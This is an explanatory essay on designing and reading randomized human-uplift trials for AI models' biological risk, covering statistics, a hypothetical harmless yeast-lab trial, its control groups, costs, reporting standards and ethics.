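The stricter level prevents about 40 false alarms but adds 30 missed effects, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 1.35 times as bad as a false alarm. For biological weapons, most people would consider a miss far worse than that. But if only 10 of the 1,000 trials involved a real effect, the stricter level would prevent about 45 false alarms and add just 3 misses, so it would be worthwhile if a miss were less than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The dispute over thresholds is therefore partly about how common dangerous models are.

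The significance threshold can depend on the purpose. A threshold of 0.005 is sensible for announcing as an established fact that a model causes uplift. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards can act on much weaker evidence, as long as it says it is doing so. *Principles and Guidelines* allows this, because it also asks for effect sizes with confidence intervals and recommends grading the strength of evidence rather than just calling a result significant or not.

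Active Site's cell-culture results would not meet the stricter level. The main result from Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks would easily meet it, if its confidence interval is right.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because they label its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, that way in the results section. Most readers will take it to mean that novices with AI got 4.16 times as many answers right, but the published accuracies of about 5% without AI and 17% with it give a risk ratio of about 3.4.

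The two measures are related by a formula:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)

With a base rate of exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of 3.6, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The risk ratio is slightly above 3.4 because the published accuracies are rounded. The effect is still large, so the mistake in wording doesn't change the paper's main conclusion. The mistake could matter a great deal if someone compared 4.16 with a threshold that a developer had set for a ratio of scores.

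The gap between the measures is larger where success is more common, as three of the task sets show.

| Task set | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human-pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 17.5 |

Describing the coding result as "17.5 times more accurate" would be wrong, because even a perfect score would be only six times the control group's.

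The study's six sets of written questions had 206 questions in total, most of them answered by about two people each. The roughly 390 answers came from only ten people, who gave nearly 40 each. Answers from one person tend to resemble one another, because someone who is careful or good at searching will do better across the whole study. As a result, 390 answers from ten people contain less information than one answer each from 390 people.

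Because each person worked both with and without AI, differences in general ability mostly cancel out, but differences in how much each person gains from AI do not. If these gains have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average gain of ten people estimates the average for novices in general with a margin of error of about 11 points. Only recruiting more people would reduce that margin, however many questions each person answers.

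A statistical model can account for this by letting both ability and the benefit from AI vary between people. Zhang and colleagues describe such a model for their analysis of writing style. For the headline figure, they say only that they adjusted for variability, so it is unclear whether the interval is wide enough.

The finding that AI helped novices with these questions would hold even if the published interval were much too narrow. If the study contained only a quarter as much information as that interval implies, the interval would be twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, running from about 1.6 to 10.9, and would still exclude an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect. The evidence that AI helped is therefore strong, but a true odds ratio of 2 would be much less surprising than the published interval suggests.

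## How would a sound evaluation be designed?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new AI model helps people with no laboratory training do hands-on lab work. In a hypothetical trial, novices spend one day trying to grow baker's yeast and a second day estimating how many living cells a sample contains.

### The claim and the task

The developer writes down the claim it wants to test and leaves the numbers blank. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template, which for this trial would read: "Among adults with no laboratory training, two days' access to the model raised the share who estimated the number of living cells correctly by __ percentage points (95% confidence interval __ to __), compared with the internet alone." According to the paper, a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. "AI makes bioterrorism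 easier" doesn't fit, because it doesn't specify a group of people, a comparison or a time period.

Evaluators also have to state what period the claim applies to. A practitioner in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) complained that people often confuse how well users work with AI now with how well they would after a few more years of practice. The yeast trial can only show how well people use AI now.

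Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, list five qualities of a good laboratory task, in order of importance.

| Quality | Meaning | In the yeast trial |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No likely mistake can create a hazard. | Baker's yeast is harmless, and staff watch everyone. |
| Resolving | Few people without AI can finish, so there is room for improvement. | A pilot measures how many can. |
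| Representative | The task resembles work that the actor in question would have to do. | Handling and counting cells is common laboratory work. |
| Segmented | People who fail one part can still attempt the next. | Everyone gets a fresh, tested sample on the second morning. |
| Objective | Success doesn't depend on an observer's opinion. | An estimate counts as correct if it is within 25% of the laboratory's own measurement. |

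The yeast trial is weakest on representativeness because it covers only one kind of skill. The practitioner who warned against confusing present and future use of AI also told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

The task that Romero-Severson and colleagues used turned out to be too easy, so they suggest adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples or missing ingredients, that people without AI would find hard to diagnose. But if researchers pick obstacles because people without AI fail at them, they build the uplift into the task. It would be safer to use problems that novices commonly run into, whether or not AI can solve them.

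The choice of equipment can also affect the result. In early tests at Los Alamos, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button. That model might have been more useful in a trial with different machines.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

The main comparison is between people with only the internet and people with the internet and unlimited use of the new model. The developer decides that an increase of 15 percentage points in the success rate would matter, and publishes this rule before recruiting anyone:

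| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The 95% confidence interval for the increase is entirely above zero, and the control tasks reveal no fault. | Treat uplift as established for this task and add safeguards. |
| The upper end of the interval is below 15 points, and people with a human tutor clearly do better than people with only the internet. | Treat an uplift of 15 points as ruled out for these people and this task. |
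| Anything else | Treat the trial as inconclusive and keep the precautions that would have applied without it. |

The last row matters most, because without it a developer could present an inconclusive trial as a reassuring one.

### Five groups and two control tasks

| Group | People | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 140 | Measures the base rate |
| Internet and up to eight questions a day to the new model | 70 | Tests whether a smaller amount of help has a smaller effect |
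| Internet and unlimited use of the new model | 140 | Measures the uplift |
| Internet and unlimited use of a weaker model | 70 | Tests whether weaker help has a smaller effect |
| Internet and a human tutor | 30 | Shows whether the task can register help |

All participants take the same short course on using AI before random assignment. The new and the weaker model run behind the same interface under the same name, so participants can't tell which one they have.

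The tutor group, whose members work with an experienced technician, is the positive control. If they do no better than people with a search engine, something other than a lack of information is stopping them, such as faulty equipment or too little time.

For the negative control, staff collect the laptops on the second afternoon and give everyone 20 minutes to build a small plastic-brick model from a printed plan. The task takes patience and careful hands, and a chatbot's advice about yeast should not help with it. Everyone also builds a similar model before the draw. If the full-AI group does better both times, the draw probably gave it more people who are good at such tasks. If it does better only on the second afternoon, its members may have been trying harder.

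Comparing the groups' brick models can't reveal every fault. For example, it won't show whether staff gave the AI groups tips about yeast, because those tips don't help anyone build a better brick model. Staff therefore answer questions from a script and log every exchange.

### The pilot and the size of the groups

A pilot with 30 people who have only the internet gives a first estimate of the base rate. If six succeed, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point increase, the trial would need 88 people per group at a base rate of 8%, 136 at 20% and 170 at 39%. The developer chooses 140 people for each of the two main groups. Halfway through, an independent statistician checks the two groups' combined success rate, without looking at them separately, and enlarges the trial if the pilot's estimate was far off.

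With 140 people per group and a base rate of 20%, the trial has an 81% chance of detecting an increase to 35%. If the model makes no difference, the trial has an 88% chance of ruling out an increase of 15 points. The difference between one of the smaller groups of 70 and the full-AI group has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the trial will show a clear gradient only if the effect is large.

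The pilot should also show whether people understand the instructions and how many questions they want to ask. The limit of eight questions a day works only if most people would otherwise ask more. For written tasks, one practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could act as extra pilot participants and find confusing instructions cheaply. But agents can't handle yeast, and they may not get stuck where a person would.

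### Running the trial

The researchers measure each participant's experience with AI and with practical work, then randomise participants separately within each level of experience. Assessors receive coded samples and estimates.

To prevent contamination, participants use laptops that block AI services. They go home for one night and learn the second day's task only in the morning, so a control participant who asks a chatbot that evening gains little. The researchers also have to decide how to pay participants. Paskov and colleagues point out that a bonus for success makes participants more like motivated attackers but also tempts the control group to cheat.

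After the trial, the researchers hold an amnesty in which participants can admit to using AI and still keep their full pay. It is better to keep those who admit it in the main analysis, as Active Site's team did, although some practitioners suggested removing them. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to, with a separate estimate for those who followed the rules. It recommends stopping rules as well. This trial might pause if staff catch more than 10% of the control group using AI.

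The model must stay the same throughout the study. One practitioner noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, although its name had not changed, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but if it reaches only some, people in the same group have received different treatments. The developer in this example can freeze its own model. An outside team would need a written promise from the provider not to change the model, and could ask it the same ten questions every morning to check for unannounced changes.

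### What different results would mean

The table shows invented success rates on the second day's task. "Limited AI" means eight questions a day to the new model.

| Internet only | Limited AI | Full AI | Weaker model | Tutor | Brick models | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 45% | 29% | 70% | No difference | The model causes uplift, which seems to grow with the amount and quality of help. |
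| 20% | 41% | 42% | 40% | 70% | No difference | AI probably causes uplift, but a few questions or a weaker model may be enough. Restricting only the new model might achieve little. |
| 20% | 20% | 45% | 21% | 70% | No difference | Uplift seems to require long use of the new model, so a limit on questions might prevent it. |
| 20% | 30% | 45% | 29% | 70% | Full-AI group 18 points ahead | Skill, effort or treatment also differed, so the model may not have caused the whole 25-point lead. |
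| 20% | 21% | 22% | 20% | 70% | No difference | The trial rules out an uplift of 15 points for these people on this task. |
| 20%, but a third of the group used AI | 21% | 22% | 20% | 70% | No difference | The trial doesn't rule out an uplift of 15 points. |
| 20% | 21% | 22% | 20% | 23% | No difference | The task doesn't register help, so the trial says nothing about the model. |
| 20% | 39% | 22% | 21% | 70% | No difference | The main comparison shows no clear uplift. The limited-AI result needs a new trial. |

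Even when all the AI groups do equally well, as in the second row, the result could be an artefact. People with any chatbot may have been more hopeful than people without one, which could have made them more careful with the yeast. The equal results on the brick models count against this explanation, but not decisively, because people may have felt hopeful only about the task where they had help. Reading the chat logs would show whether successful participants got the decisive step from the model. It is also uncertain whether the groups really did about equally well, since the difference between 42% and 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

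AI use in the control group can change a trial's conclusion even if the observed success rates stay the same. With success rates of 20% in the control group and 22% in the AI group, the upper end of the confidence interval for the uplift is about 12 points, which is below the limit of 15. But if a third of the control group used AI and benefited as much as the AI group did, the trial measured only two-thirds of the true effect. Correcting for this raises the upper end to about 18 points, which is above the limit.

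The near-doubling of people's success in the last row could be due to chance, though a newspaper could report it as an effect of AI. The developer had named a different comparison in advance, and with several groups, one will sometimes stand out by chance. People with unlimited access may also have relied on the model too much. A new trial with the limited group as the main comparison could test these explanations.

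### Would practised users do better?

A trial measures both what a model knows and how well participants use it. In an account of Active Site's trial published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial warns that such trials may understate a model's real-world effect, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI and other companies can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A practitioner at an AI company similarly told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one but might succeed after six months of practice.

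This objection is strongest against a null result. If the yeast trial finds no uplift among people with a few hours' training in AI, skilled users could still benefit. The researchers could compare skilled and unskilled users within the trial, but *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing for such a difference takes about four times as many people as testing for the average effect. They could instead recruit only people who pass a test of AI skills, which would require fewer participants. The result would then be closer to a worst case but would no longer apply to ordinary novices.

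Trials can also overestimate the danger. Participants in the yeast trial get a working laboratory and all their materials, while an attacker would have to find both without attracting attention. Researchers also cannot recruit attackers, so they must rely on students or professionals with quite different motives. METR's account acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials over- or underestimate the real effect, and recommends using them alongside other evidence.

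### Time and money

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four people spent more than a year on it. METR considers this comparable to the cost of creating a leading biology benchmark, which it estimates at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The comparison somewhat understates the relative cost of trials, because anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model for very little money. METR replies that models beat most benchmarks within months. That makes a benchmark weaker proof that a model is worse than experts, but it can still be useful for comparing models.

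In METR's account, the main obstacle is therefore a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, rather than money. But the 93 AI safety and ethics researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues struggled most with a lack of time, funding and access to participants. Both findings can be right, because most of the respondents worked at universities, where $1.9 million is a very large grant, while for a leading AI company it is a small expense.

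The yeast trial has almost three times as many participants as Active Site's but is much shorter. If each day lasts six hours, 450 people spend 5,400 hours in the laboratory. Active Site scheduled almost 24,000 hours for its 153 participants. Because the yeast trial is shorter, it can't show whether people could complete a long project.

Speed is a harder problem than cost. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models appeared while Active Site's trial was running. METR's account proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests. Researchers would compare the uplift measured for several models with those models' benchmark scores. If higher scores go with more uplift, developers can rely on the benchmarks for models released between trials, but not otherwise.

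This is a sensible division of labour, but the check would be weak at first. Two trials a year yield few models for comparison, and at the pace of that summer about 13 new ones would appear between trials. According to the METR piece, most costs are fixed, so letting participants use an additional model is easy. But if every participant can use every model, the trial measures the models' combined effect, and estimating the effect of each one requires a separate group for each.

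The proposal also assumes that developers can tighten their safeguards after a trial finds uplift, but they can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The METR author accepts that the proposal fails in such cases, when the risk is intolerable even for a few months, or when the gap between trials is too long. A trial that continuously recruits participants as new models appear could shorten that gap.

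Safeguards take months to build as well, so METR's account advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are necessary. It also calls for pilot studies of experts now, because teams of experts attempting new research are harder to recruit than novices, and researchers don't yet have good measures of success for work nobody has done before.

### What to keep when money or time is short

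A developer should keep the written claim and decision rule, the coded samples, and the brick models in any trial, because they require almost no resources. It should also keep the internet-only group, because uplift can't be measured without it.

The developer could easily replace the tutor group with 20 people who receive instructions that a technician has tested. If they succeed, the task can detect the effect of good information. With this change, and without the limited-AI and weaker-model groups, the trial needs 300 people instead of 450.

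A developer that can run only one of the additional AI groups should choose the one that bears on its decision. The group using the weaker model is more useful for deciding whether to release the new model, and the limited group is more useful for deciding whether to restrict how much people can ask.

Shrinking the main groups to save money is usually a mistake. With 35 people in each group and a success rate of 20% in both, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −19 to +19 points, so the trial couldn't rule out an increase of 15 points. A developer who can't afford larger groups should choose a shorter task that more people can attempt, or call the study a pilot.

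Romero-Severson and colleagues disagree with this emphasis on numbers. They think people and circumstances vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in uplift studies, and would prefer detailed records of what participants do at each step. Such records proved useful in their own pilot, where a success rate would not have revealed the red button. Detailed records are a good way to learn how a model helps, but a poor way to measure how much it helps, and records of ten people can't show whether the AI group's better results were due to chance.

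*Principles and Guidelines* doesn't offer a reduced version for small teams because it argues that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. For example, a large sample doesn't correct for biased grading. Still, a team that can't do everything could start by leaving out the weaker-model group, which loses information without making the main comparison unfair.

Companies often release products to customers in stages, and some developers could use this to gather evidence as well. If a developer randomized the order in which laboratories doing harmless research received a new biology model, it could compare how quickly those with and without access finished their experiments. This would measure how much the model helps professionals in their normal work, but would provide little evidence about novices.

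### Two standards for reporting

Readers of a finished evaluation need enough detail to check it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often omit how much time participants had, such as a day or a week, and whether their task was to answer multiple-choice questions or plan a project.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria under six headings and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

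| Heading | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The actor and danger in question, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who graded the answers and how well the graders agreed |
| How the model was tested | The exact version, the active safeguards and the prompts and tools |
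| The model's performance | Average scores, margins of error and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, and how the researchers recruited them, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | What would have proved the conclusion wrong, predictions for future models, the time available to study the results before release, and any disagreements about them |

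The items on timing and disagreement are unusual, and they are useful because without them an outsider could hardly find out, for example, that evaluators had only two days to interpret a result or that one of them thought the model was dangerous.

STREAM rates only the reporting, so a full description of a bad test can score well. It is also mainly for tests of models alone. An appendix gives preliminary advice on human studies, including on training both groups to use AI and handling participants who use it too little or too much. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the main criteria are not sufficient for such studies.

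*Principles and Guidelines* helps fill this gap with 33 guidelines for trials with people. They fall under five principles, which concern whether the test measures the intended skill, whether AI caused the difference, to whom the result applies, whether the statistics support the conclusion and whether others can check the work. Some guidelines go beyond good reporting. Researchers should state beforehand how they expect AI to help and why it might not, for example because people don't use it or because they copy its errors. They should also look for harm in both groups, such as participants losing the ability to do the work without AI.

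The paper describes four levels of checking: researchers can say what they did, share their data and materials, have an independent party verify them, and have others repeat the analysis or the study. It cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences to show why the last level matters. When other researchers reanalysed the same data, 74% reached the same general conclusion, but only 34% got closely matching numbers. When researchers repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large as the originals. If uplift trials behave similarly, a single result of 25 points should not be the basis for a precise forecast.

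The guidelines are a sensible checklist, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Meeting all 33 would take a lot of work. The 16 studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants, too few for many of the subgroup comparisons the guidelines recommend.

### Ethics and publication

An ethics board should review the trial before it starts. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this even where the law doesn't require it, partly because it makes the research more legitimate. Participants need to know that the researchers will record their conversations with the model, and they must be free to leave. If the trial uses a model without safeguards, the researchers should also monitor what people ask it and revoke their access when the trial ends.

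Giving participants a hazardous task would be unethical, even if the results were more realistic, because it would endanger them and teach some of them a dangerous skill. A harmless substitute avoids these risks but leaves some uncertainty about how far the results apply to the dangerous task.

Some secrecy about results is reasonable. Practitioners did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, for security or commercial reasons. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement. Practitioners also suggested giving different readers different amounts of detail, and asking an advisory board of scientists and security specialists what is safe to release.

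Little about the yeast trial needs to be kept secret, but in a trial closer to a real threat, the developer should withhold hazardous instructions, methods of getting round safeguards, and the parts of chat logs that contain either. It could still publish the number of people in each group, how long they worked, what help they had, how many succeeded and how the graders judged them. Those details would let readers check the claim of uplift without helping anyone carry out an attack.
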